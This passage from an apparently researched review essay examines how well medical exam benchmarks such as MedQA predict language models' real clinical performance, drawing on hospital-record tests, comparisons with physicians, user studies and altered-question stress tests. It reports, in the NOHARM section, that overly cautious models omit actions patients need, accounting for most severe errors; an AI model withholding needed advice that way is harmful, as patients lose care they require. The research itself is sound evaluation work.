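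GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy, 64.1%, followed by Gemini 3.0 Pro at 61.3%. GPT-4o scored 50.6%. Ren and colleagues see these scores as evidence of a large gap between exam performance and real clinical decisions. But the answer key records what one hospital did, and two good doctors might well choose different drugs for the same patient. Without physicians' scores on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of GPT-5's 36% shortfall reflects mistakes.

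The smaller models tell us more about MedQA, because Ren and colleagues ran 19 of them on both tests. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.57, close to Kim and Yoon's figure. Ten of the thirteen medically fine-tuned models beat their base models on MR-Bench, but the gains often didn't match those on MedQA:

| Fine-tuned model | Base model | Change on MedQA (points) | Change on MR-Bench (points) |
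|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | +13.5 | −10.2 |
| m1-7B-23K | Qwen2.5 7B | +13.7 | −1.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | +8.2 | +0.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | +20.5 | +8.8 |
| BioMed-R1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | +25.1 | +11.2 |
| AdaThink-Med 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | +6.3 | +11.5 |

MedGemma 4B is the clearest case of exam gains that didn't carry over to real patient cases. Its score fell 18 points on choosing procedures and two on choosing drugs. The small drop for m1 could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues suggest that current medical training data, which come largely from exams or other models, may not reflect the complexity of real records.

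The effect of training also depends on the base model. The HuatuoGPT-o1 training added 8.8 points to Llama's score but almost nothing to Qwen's, which started 12 points higher. Llama may have started low partly because it did poorly on questions with several right answers. If so, almost any further training in answering questions might have helped.

Seven of the medical models started from the same Llama 3.1 model. All seven improved on both tests, but the correlation between their MedQA and MR-Bench scores is almost exactly zero. With only seven models, the margin of error is wide, from about −0.75 to 0.75. Still, the shared base model makes this a cleaner comparison than one across unrelated models. The result is weak evidence that when developers train a model on medicine, a larger gain on MedQA does not guarantee a larger gain on hospital decisions.

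### Models and doctors on the same patients

When doctors and models work on the same cases, we can tell a hard task from a weak model. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*, made this comparison with 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each listed likely diagnoses at three stages, using only the text in the record at that point. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. These are the shares of cases in which the list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one:

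| Stage | o1 (%) | Physician 1 (%) | Physician 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician, but at admission only two more. The graders mostly said they couldn't tell whether a list came from a person or a model, so bias for or against AI is unlikely to explain the result. But they agreed with each other only moderately (κ = 0.51).

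This is strong evidence that models have learned more than how to take exams. The task had no answer options to exploit, and a model is unlikely to have seen these patients' private records in training. Hints in the doctors' notes are also an unlikely explanation for o1's results, because its lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. Its accuracy doesn't show whether it recognised typical presentations or worked through the findings.

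The comparison covered only part of emergency medicine. The physicians couldn't see or examine the patients, so they lacked information they normally use. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient.

In other experiments, the team tested o1-preview, an earlier version, on written cases. On five cases about managing patients, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. On 18 cases with diagnoses too dangerous to miss, it did not list a significantly larger share of those diagnoses than doctors did. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, described the results as "superhuman", a word that does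 not appear in the published title or abstract.

*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* (2026) used the records of 154 emergency patients at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, and found that language models had a similar advantage over less experienced doctors. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right in 90.0% of cases and ChatGPT-4o in 86.0%, compared with 77.5% for junior emergency doctors.

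Both studies show that models with high exam scores can also diagnose real patients from their records. They don't show that MedQA ranks models well, since showing this would require testing many models on the same patients.

### Does a high exam score mean safer advice?

A correct diagnosis can still come with dangerous advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 31 models on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each case came with a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Specialists and other physicians rated every action on how appropriate it was and how much harm could follow from taking it or leaving it out. This produced 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions, and three scores for each model:

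- Safety measures how well the model avoids harm, with more weight on severe errors.
- Completeness is the share of cases in which the model recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm.
- Restraint measures how far it sticks to clearly appropriate actions and avoids doubtful ones.

Wu and colleagues compared these scores with results on five existing benchmarks. Safety correlated significantly with only two, neither of them a medical exam: GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions (*r* = 0.61), and LMArena, where people vote on models' answers (*r* = 0.64). MedQA correlated significantly only with Restraint (*r* = 0.51), and no benchmark correlated significantly with Completeness.

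The lack of a significant correlation between MedQA scores and safety does not show that the two are unrelated. With 31 models, any correlation below about 0.36 would miss significance, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. The models were also recent, and recent models tend to have similar, high MedQA scores, which weakens any correlation. GPQA-Diamond may have correlated better with safety only because its scores still separated strong models from weaker ones. If so, the result is consistent with general capability as an explanation for safer advice.

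The link with Restraint is only partly an advantage, because Wu and colleagues found that Safety was highest at intermediate levels of Restraint. Very cautious models leave out things the patient needs, and such omissions made up 77% of the severe errors. The top five models each made about 12 to 15 severe errors over the 100 cases and the worst made about 40, while recommending nothing would have produced 29. Each MedQA item has one best answer, so it can't test whether a model would leave out the second and third things a patient needs.

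Some of the omissions may be a matter of style. In a 2026 revision of the study, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing that the model had implied but not stated. Doctors omit things too. In the 2025 version, ten internists worked on 30 of the cases with ordinary reference tools but no AI, and the best model scored 9.7 points higher on Safety than they did. A model can still make severe errors while giving safer advice than generalist doctors, since even the model with the lowest rate made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases.

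### Failures of knowledge and failures of communication

In all these tests, researchers gave the model a written case and graded its reply. A patient using a chatbot has to describe the problem and then decide how to act on the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied both steps in a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. They then named the conditions they had considered and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

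The models knew the relevant conditions, but most of that knowledge never reached the participants' answers:

| Situation | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The control group did better than the people with chatbots at naming a relevant condition, and about equally well at choosing what to do.

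Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see where information was lost. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important facts, and in nine of those the facts never came up. Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. The models also made mistakes. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

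The missing facts were at least partly a failure of the models, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter and doctors learn to ask about them. The early studies of doctors described this skill as part of clinical reasoning, but a MedQA item can't test it because it already contains the facts.

Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average, so communication problems don't explain all their errors. A model could name a relevant condition and still misjudge how urgent it was.

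Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions to see whether the benchmark could have predicted the failures. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

This result shows that a good MedQA score is no evidence that people will get good advice from a chatbot. It doesn't show that MedQA fails to measure medical knowledge. The models could name a relevant condition almost every time, so even a perfect test of that knowledge would have had little variation to measure. Each scenario also had only about 24 matching questions, so chance made the MedQA scores noisy. Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real people. When another language model played the patient,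 it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people on this task.

These three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle conversations better. But in *MentalHospital* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric interviews, medical trainees still outscored Baichuan-M2, the best medical model tested, by an average of 27 points on five objective measures of clinical competence, and experts outscored it by 37. Graders rated the experts above the best models for interviewing, but below them for diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment. We would expect this pattern if models are better at using information than at getting it from a patient.

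Doctors can also gain little from using a model that performs well on its own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why access to GPT-4 helped so little.

The 2026 revision by Wu and colleagues reports a better result. Each of 101 physicians worked on two cases with GPT-5.4, two with conventional resources and two with a free choice of tools. Access to AI significantly improved the physicians' plans, but many physicians barely used it, and they left out many of its appropriate suggestions. If they had added everything the model suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the model's. The loss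 is therefore at least partly avoidable, and it depends on how physicians use the model, which an exam score for the model alone can't measure.

### What doctors' exam scores predict

Human doctors' scores on medical exams predict their patients' outcomes to some extent. Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital admissions for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania, all treated by doctors who had trained abroad. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, they found that a score one standard deviation higher on Step 2 CK, the clinical knowledge part of the USMLE, was associated with about 4% lower mortality, or roughly 96 deaths instead of 100.

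*The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2023) extended this work to 196,881 admissions and 1,765 doctors, including US graduates. It again linked higher scores to fewer deaths, and also to shorter stays. A critic of the study notes in The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) that its authors came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the exam.

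A study of nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors found a similar result for a different exam, the certification exam of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). According to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), doctors with higher scores had better patient outcomes, but supervisors' ratings during training showed no such link. ABIM has an interest in this finding too, but it is evidence against the view that written exams are irrelevant to practice. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links low scores on two postgraduate exams to later sanctions against doctors.

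The effects on patients are modest, partly because many other things affect whether a patient survives. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025) attributes 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals, so even a perfect measure of a doctor's ability could explain only a small part of the variation. Since the human exam can't predict patient outcomes closely, it would be unfair to reject MedQA for the same limitation.

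The results for doctors still don't show that a model with a high exam score would help patients. The studies were observational, so the exam may predict outcomes because people who study hard for it are also careful with patients. A model's score isn't evidence of such habits. All these doctors could also interview and examine patients, so the studies don't show how patients would fare with someone who had only the exam knowledge, which Bean and colleagues' results suggest is a fair description of the chatbots they tested. Alaa and colleagues add that examiners refined licensing exams over decades by watching how people perform. For models, researchers would have to establish the link between scores and outcomes separately, by comparing many models' exam scores with the results of their advice to the same kinds of patients.

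## Questions changed so that familiar patterns mislead

A hospital note differs from an exam question in length, wording, format and difficulty, so a model's lower score on real patients has many possible causes. Researchers can narrow these down by changing one feature of an exam question and giving both versions to the same model. The model's size, training and medical knowledge stay the same, so a change in its answers cannot be due to a difference in general capability, the common cause that makes correlations between tests hard to interpret.

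The original and changed questions have to be given to the same model with the same prompt. The chance level also has to stay the same, because extra answer options lower the score of any model that guesses. The changed question needs a correct answer key. It must also be about as hard as the original for someone who works through the case, or the score may drop only because the question is harder.

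Answers also shift under changes that should make no difference. Du, Zhao and colleagues measured this in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), testing 23 models on 15 medical datasets without letting them write out their reasoning. When the answer options were shuffled, Google's Gemma 4 31B changed 6.3% of its answers, but accuracy moved by 0.6 points. Baichuan M3 changed 16.6% of its answers and gained 1.4 points. So a drop of a point or two after a change means little, and many answers can change while the score stays about the same.

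Some early studies changed questions in ways that were supposed to be harmless. In 2024, researchers swapped brand and generic drug names in MedQA and MedMCQA, and models' scores fell by 1 to 10%. MedFuzz, a method from the same year, has one language model rewrite a MedQA question until another model switches from the right answer to a wrong one. The rewrites add patient details that should not fool a doctor. Because the first model can keep trying, MedFuzz shows that a weakness exists, but not how often ordinary wording would trigger it.

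### When the right answer is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed questions more drastically, replacing the right answer in each of 100 sampled MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, then answered both versions of those 68 questions.

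| Model | Right on the original (of 68) | Right on the changed version (of 68) | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (93%) | 57 (84%) | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) | 26 |

These figures come from the article's table. The article's text assigns the middle three losses differently, but only the table's version matches the scores before and after. The published confidence intervals are also odd, because every endpoint is a multiple of 1/74, as if they came from a set of 74 questions. These problems don't matter for the large drops, but they do for DeepSeek-R1, whose loss is close to what chance could produce. On an exact test, six questions lost and none gained give p = 0.03, but seven lost and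 one gained would give 0.07.

The two versions require somewhat different reasoning, although Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning hasn't changed and that a model that truly reasons should therefore do equally well on both. In the usual format, a candidate faced with the man with tearing chest pain only has to see that a dissection fits better than the other three diagnoses. If "None of the other answers" replaces the dissection, the candidate has to reject a heart attack outright, and an electrocardiogram without ST-segment changes doesn't exclude one. People would presumably find this harder too, but Bedi and colleagues tested no doctors or students, so nobody knows how much of the drop people would share.

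The differences between models partly answer this objection. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each got 63 of the original questions right, but on the changed ones DeepSeek-R1 got 57 and Gemini only 40. The changed questions were therefore mostly solvable, and something other than their difficulty separated the two models. The two models with the smallest losses, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are also the two whose developers trained them to reason at length. But DeepSeek-R1 may simply know more medicine than Gemini, and the original questions may have been too easy to show the difference.

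The design also doesn't control for a model's tendency to choose or avoid the option "None of the other answers." This option was correct in all 68 changed questions, so a model would have scored 100% by always choosing it and zero by always avoiding it, regardless of its medical knowledge. Replacing a wrong answer with this option in half of the questions would separate that tendency from the ability to recognize when the option is correct.

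A much larger study found both habits. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested 21 models on official exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff, some of them in both Polish and English. One of their alterations replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct". These are results for the final exam that Polish medical graduates take:

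| Model | Polish, original (%) | Polish, changed (%) | English, original (%) | English, changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 89.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.4 | 12.6 | 82.6 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.5 | 9.9 | 74.6 | 15.7 |
| MediPhi | 33.5 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 20.1 |

Random guessing among five options would score 20%. Llama and Gemma scored well below that, so they must have been avoiding the new option, "none". MediPhi, a small medical model, nearly doubled its score in Polish when the right answers were removed. Lasik and colleagues attribute this to an excessive preference for "none", so the increase is not evidence of better medical reasoning.

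Llama 3.3 70B scored 43% on Bedi and colleagues' changed questions, where it could reason before answering, and 14% on the English version of the Polish exam, where it had to answer immediately with a letter. The exams differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that writing out reasoning helps a model detect that the right answer is missing.

Lasik and colleagues also selected their questions with automatic text filters rather than having a doctor check them. In Bedi and colleagues' sample, 32 of 100 altered questions failed a doctor's check. If a similar share of the Polish questions had no clear right answer after the change, even a perfect candidate could be sure of only about two thirds of the marks.

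In the study's headline result, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77.3% to 47.0%. That result averages the change just described with two others, in which models had to list every correct statement or every correct answer instead of choosing a ready-made combination. A reply counted only if the whole list was right. When Qwen had to list every correct statement on questions from the Polish final exam, its score fell from 84% to 63%. Much of that drop could come from stricter scoring. If each question had five statements, a model that judged 91% of statements correctly would get the whole list right only about 62% of the time.

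In the fourth alteration, Lasik and colleagues removed the answer options. Qwen averaged 63% across the exams, compared with 75% for all questions in their original form. Only a subset of the questions was open-ended, and another language model graded the answers, agreeing substantially but imperfectly with medical experts (κ = 0.65). Still, the drop of about 12 points is much smaller than the 30 or more that Qwen lost when "none" was the right answer. Qwen could apparently produce many answers even though it had trouble detecting when those same answers were missing from a list.

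### "No brain, no brain bleed"

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) instead wrote new questions in which the familiar answer is wrong. Their test, mARC-QA, has 100 items based on the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar method when a problem needs another one.

Some items contain a strong cue and a fact that overrides it. In others, it is tempting to act when the sensible choice is to seek more information, which is an option in 53 of the 100 items. A third kind gives a test result near the usual treatment threshold for a patient to whom that threshold doesn't apply.

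In the clearest example, a patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Medical texts often mention these drugs together with bleeding in the brain, so a brain bleed looks like the obvious answer. But the question also states that the patient has no brain. Kim and colleagues reason that a patient without a brain cannot have a brain bleed, so the candidate should reject that answer.

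One question described a lethargic patient without a brain. GPT-4o suggested a bleed because the patient's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, was abnormal, but an abnormal EEG is expected in someone without a brain. The correct answer was to ask for more history, since the patient might always have been lethargic.

The logic is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues rule out "intracranial hemorrhage", but doctors use that term for any bleeding inside the skull, including bleeding around the brain. A living patient would presumably also have at least a brainstem. Asking for more history is still sensible, but a model that raises the possibility of a bleed is making a smaller mistake than the slogan implies.

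OpenAI's o1 made a less excusable error on a question about measuring blood pressure in a patient with an amputated limb. Its answer was that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead with special cuffs, which do not exist.

Five physicians averaged 66% on mARC-QA. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. The physicians had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, and the questions average almost 200 words. The physicians might have done better with more time, so the real gap could be larger.

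Unlike the "none" experiments, mARC-QA doesn't pair its questions with versions in which the familiar answer is right, such as one where the same patient has a brain and does have a bleed. We therefore can't tell how many of a model's errors come from the misleading cue and how many it would have made anyway. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that the test measures the Einstellung effect in particular.

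### Why hard questions can push scores below chance

At least three of the five physicians missed each of 20 questions, and the group's accuracy on those 20 was only 36%. Selecting questions because most physicians missed them could produce that low score even if the 20 were no harder than the rest. If five people each have a 66% chance of answering any question correctly, about 22 questions in 100 will have a majority of wrong answers, and the group's accuracy on those will be about 35%.

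Only three items were missed by at least four of the physicians, fewer than the five we would expect by chance. A wrong answer key would make nearly all the physicians miss the same item, so this result fits Kim and colleagues' view that the test has few faulty questions. Their own argument for that view is weaker. They say that DeepSeek-R1 was usually either consistently right or consistently wrong on the 20 questions, and that flawed questions would have made its answers inconsistent. But a model that consistently gives the true answer will consistently be marked wrong when the key is mistaken.

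The selection of questions matters much more in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026), which tested 77 models on mARC-QA and other difficult questions. Most of the questions came from MedAgentsBench, which keeps only items that fewer than half of an earlier set of systems had answered correctly. Many open models did no better than random guessing, and even the best struggled to pass 50%. In one set of results, Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.3% on the hard MedQA items, compared with 23.0% for random guessing. The same model answered 81% of Bedi and colleagues' unaltered MedQA questions correctly.

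A model that knows nothing and guesses will score at about chance level, however hard the questions are. To score below chance, it has to favor particular wrong answers or fail to give usable answers. The filter selects questions with tempting wrong answers, and new models often choose the same wrong answers because they learned from similar text.

The filter also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and that most models miss these and 80 others. The filter keeps those 100, so the share with a wrong key rises from 2% to 20%. A model that knew all the medicine would score 80% on them. Low scores on such a set show that models share weaknesses, but not how much those weaknesses affect an ordinary MedQA score.

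Merenda and colleagues also sorted 150 questions by the kind of reasoning they require, and found that all models struggled with induction (inferring a general rule from observations). But all 50 induction questions came from the filtered part of PubMedQA, and even OpenAI's o3, the best model overall, did worse than random guessing on that benchmark. The low induction scores may reflect which PubMedQA questions passed the filter more than how well the models handle induction.

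### Missing and misleading images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of stress tests on six models that can read images as well as text. *Nature Medicine* later published the work, but the figures here are from the preprint. Most of the questions came from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, and paired a short case with one or more images.

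Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. A written case can contain enough information for a diagnosis, so neither result is alarming by itself. Clinicians in the study judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text.

Gu and colleagues therefore picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Random guessing would score 20%.

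| Model | Image and text (%) | Text only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 |

GPT-4o scored below chance because it often refused to answer. The other models guessed, which is understandable because the prompt told them to reply only with an option, but their guesses were too accurate to be random.

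Gu and colleagues narrowed down the source of the extra accuracy by replacing the wrong options, one at a time, with answers to unrelated questions. As more options were replaced, GPT-5's score without the images fell steadily from 38% to 20%, which is chance. Its score with the images rose from 66% to 91%, because the unrelated options were easy to reject. GPT-5 must therefore have been getting its clues from the original wrong options. It may have memorized the set of options in training, or used the tendency of question writers to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. DeepSeek-V3's score on Glianorex questions with only the options visible suggests that it also got clues from the options.

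Other results in the series are weaker evidence than Gu and colleagues suggest. When they shuffled the answer options, GPT-5 got ten fewer of 175 questions right without the images and eight more right with them. They treat the drop as a sign of shortcuts and the gain as probably random, although the two changes are almost the same size.

The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", and GPT-5's text-only score rose by five points. They take this as evidence that models don't treat "Unknown" as a way to abstain. A model that ignored "Unknown" would have only four options to guess from, which alone would raise its score by about four points. The increase supports their interpretation, but the instruction to pick an answer would also encourage models to ignore "Unknown".

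The image swaps come closest to making a familiar pattern mislead. In 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a different option correct, without changing the text. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. Some models may have relied on a remembered link between the question and its old answer. The new images may also have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Showing the same images with newly written questions would help separate these explanations, because the models could not have learned old answers to new questions.

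### Do newer models lose less?

GPT-5 and the other models in these stress tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may be out of date. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) ran similar tests on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using 100 MedQA questions without images. In one condition, he replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers is correct". In another, he removed the description of the patient and added an option saying that there was not enough information. The best models failed on about one question in ten and the worst on about one in five. In Bedi and colleagues' study, failure rates on the changed questions ranged from 16% to 57%.

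Some of this apparent progress may come from how Afrasyab ran the test. His prompt told the models that one option might say the answer was missing, and to choose it if appropriate. He also counted "none" as correct on all 100 questions, whereas the clinician in the earlier study had accepted it on only 68 of 100. The newest models may therefore be choosing "none" even on some questions where a doctor would accept the second-best answer.

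Models still struggle with harder questions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports how often eleven models picked one of the remaining options after the correct one was removed. When the instructions allowed them to answer "none", the rates ranged from 12% to 97.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every benchmark, but it still picked a wrong option for 54% of such questions on MedXpertQA-MM, a difficult medical test with images, compared with 17% on a reading test. Some of these failures reflect gaps in knowledge, because a model that can't identify the correct answer can't detect that it is missing. Researchers could separate these from other failures by counting only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

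Letting models reason before answering may also account for much of the improvement. Du and colleagues found in October 2026 that most models required to answer immediately were still poor at recognising when the right answer was missing. This was true even of models that had high accuracy and gave stable answers when the options were shuffled.

Newer models can be better than older ones at answering questions when the information needed to answer them is missing. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, Gemini 3.6 Flash got 56% of the questions right without the passages, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 67%. The later model may have guessed better from the questions and options, or it may have seen more of the test in training. Either way, a smaller drop on some altered questions doesn't mean that models rely less on shortcuts.

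In open-ended conversations, the result depends on who grades the replies. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether the models' replies were suitably cautious. On a sample of 50 replies, four language models acting as judges approved between 66% and 84%, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%. Of the 33 different messages in the sample, 14 could still be answered after the cut, so the test was not always fair.

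### Missing reasoning or fragile reasoning?

A large drop shows that a model's original score depended on whatever the researchers changed, but the model may still have been reasoning. The trainee doctors who were misled by a second 55-year-old banker could reason about electrocardiograms, but their reasoning was fragile enough that an irrelevant resemblance could derail it.

A hint that contains no medicine can help show whether a model fails from habit or from a lack of medical ability. If its score recovers with the hint, it must already have had the ability. Griot's experiment with MetaMedQA, a modified version of MedQA, comes close to this test. After a simple warning, GPT-4o identified about half of the unanswerable questions, so about half of its failures were due to habit. A warning could also make a model reject questions it can answer, so a fair test has to include plenty of those.

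Models' written explanations suggest that the failures are of several kinds. *MedEinst* (2026) uses cases in which one key finding points away from the diagnosis that the rest of the case suggests, and sorts the errors of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into three groups:

- The model never mentions the key finding.
- It mentions the finding but chooses the most common diagnosis anyway, without testing it properly.
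- It notices the conflict and invents a mechanism that makes the finding fit the wrong diagnosis.

In the third kind of error, which the paper associates with advanced models such as GPT-5, the model identifies the evidence against its diagnosis but explains it away, as doctors sometimes do. This is hard to describe as an absence of reasoning. GPT-5 classified the errors, including its own, but human experts agreed closely with it on a sample (κ above 0.8).

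Kim and colleagues' questions would make a cleaner test if each were paired with a version that left out the overriding fact, and if models answered both versions with and without a general reminder to look for details that rule out the obvious answer. If a model failed only when the overriding fact was present, and the reminder fixed this without lowering its score on the other version, its reasoning would be fragile. If the reminder made no difference, the model might lack the reasoning or the medical knowledge that the question requires. Asking it directly about the fact, for example whether someone without a brain can have a normal EEG, would help to show which it lacked.

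## Which questions models get right, and whether they have seen them before

Researchers can also learn from unaltered questions by checking which ones each model gets right. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models from six developers on 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the later parts of the USMLE. The models first answered in the usual format. On every benchmark except PubMedQA, they then answered without seeing the options and finally tried to recreate each question from its options alone.

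The tests date from September 2026. Most of the analysis covers twelve of the models, a smaller and a larger one from each developer.

| Benchmark | Best model (%) | GPT-4 in 2023 (%) | Human experts (%) | Questions all twelve models got right (%) | Questions all twelve missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.7 | 86.1 | 87 | 52 | 0.9 |
| MedMCQA | 83.8 | 73.7 | 90 | 40 | 4.8 |
| PubMedQA | 81.6 | 81.2 | 78 | 57 | 8.4 |
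| MedBullets | 89.1 | – | – | 33 | 1.7 |

Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna share the top MedQA score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got three fewer of the 1,273 questions right. All twelve models got the same 668 questions right and the same 12 wrong, so fewer than half of the questions distinguish between the models.

The four benchmarks contain 107 questions that every model missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer, which the key marks as wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the answer keys. It judged 65 of the 107 keys to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, but found no such problems in the keys for 60 questions that every model had answered correctly. No clinician checked these judgements, and Claude may make the same mistakes as the other models. Still, faulty keys probably explain some of the models' shared errors, and may explain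 why the best PubMedQA score has hardly changed since 2023.

### Taking the options away

Without the answer options, the twelve models' mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Losing the chance to guess explains only about 6 of those 31 points, since a model that knew about 76% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would score 82.3% with the options and about 76% without them.

Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that removing the options left the medical content the same, so much of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options. But some questions have no single answer without the options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, and a dentist could give dozens of true ones. Others ask for the next step in a patient's care, where several steps may be reasonable but the options include only one of them. *Validity of very short answer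 versus single best answer questions* similarly notes, of student exams, that clinical medicine is often too nuanced for one best answer.

The study removed the options from all 2,576 questions, whether or not the questions made sense without them. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted only answers that matched the key. An outside expert, a veterinarian, agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts. This shows that the grader applied the key correctly, but the key may still have left out some good answers.

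Several findings suggest that such questions matter:

- Accuracy fell by 36 points on MedMCQA, which has many short factual questions, compared with 29 on MedQA and 28 on MedBullets.
- Rejected answers still contained 21% of the key's words on average, with rarer words counting for more. The figure for a key from a random other question was 4%. Some rejected answers may have been less specific than the key or a reasonable alternative to it.
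- Lasik and colleagues removed the options only from questions that their filters judged answerable without them. Even so, a senior physician who reviewed disputed grades found answers that fitted a valid reading of the question, but not the one behind the key.

The filters also let through some faulty questions. Medical experts reviewed a sample of Lasik and colleagues' open-ended questions with models' answers, and rejected the question itself in 167 of 1,200 cases.

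Removing the answer options can also lower scores when a question has a clear answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that scores fell from 86.9% to about 70% without the options on questions about the news, which usually have one factual answer. A drop of 10 or 20 points on medical questions would therefore not be surprising, even if every question were suitable for asking without options.

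Answer options help people too, an effect medical educators call cueing. *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) describes very short written answers as a way to reduce it. Educators disagree about how much cueing matters. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* cites a review that found the format has less influence on what an exam measures than people tend to think, and researchers who argue that students can learn to pick the right option without understanding the topic. Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't test doctors without the options, so we don't know how much of the 31-point drop would also appear in people's scores.

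A fairer test would use only open questions that several clinicians had independently answered the same way. If models still lost 25 points on these questions, that would be strong evidence that their usual scores depend on the answer options.

### Do medically trained models depend more on the options?

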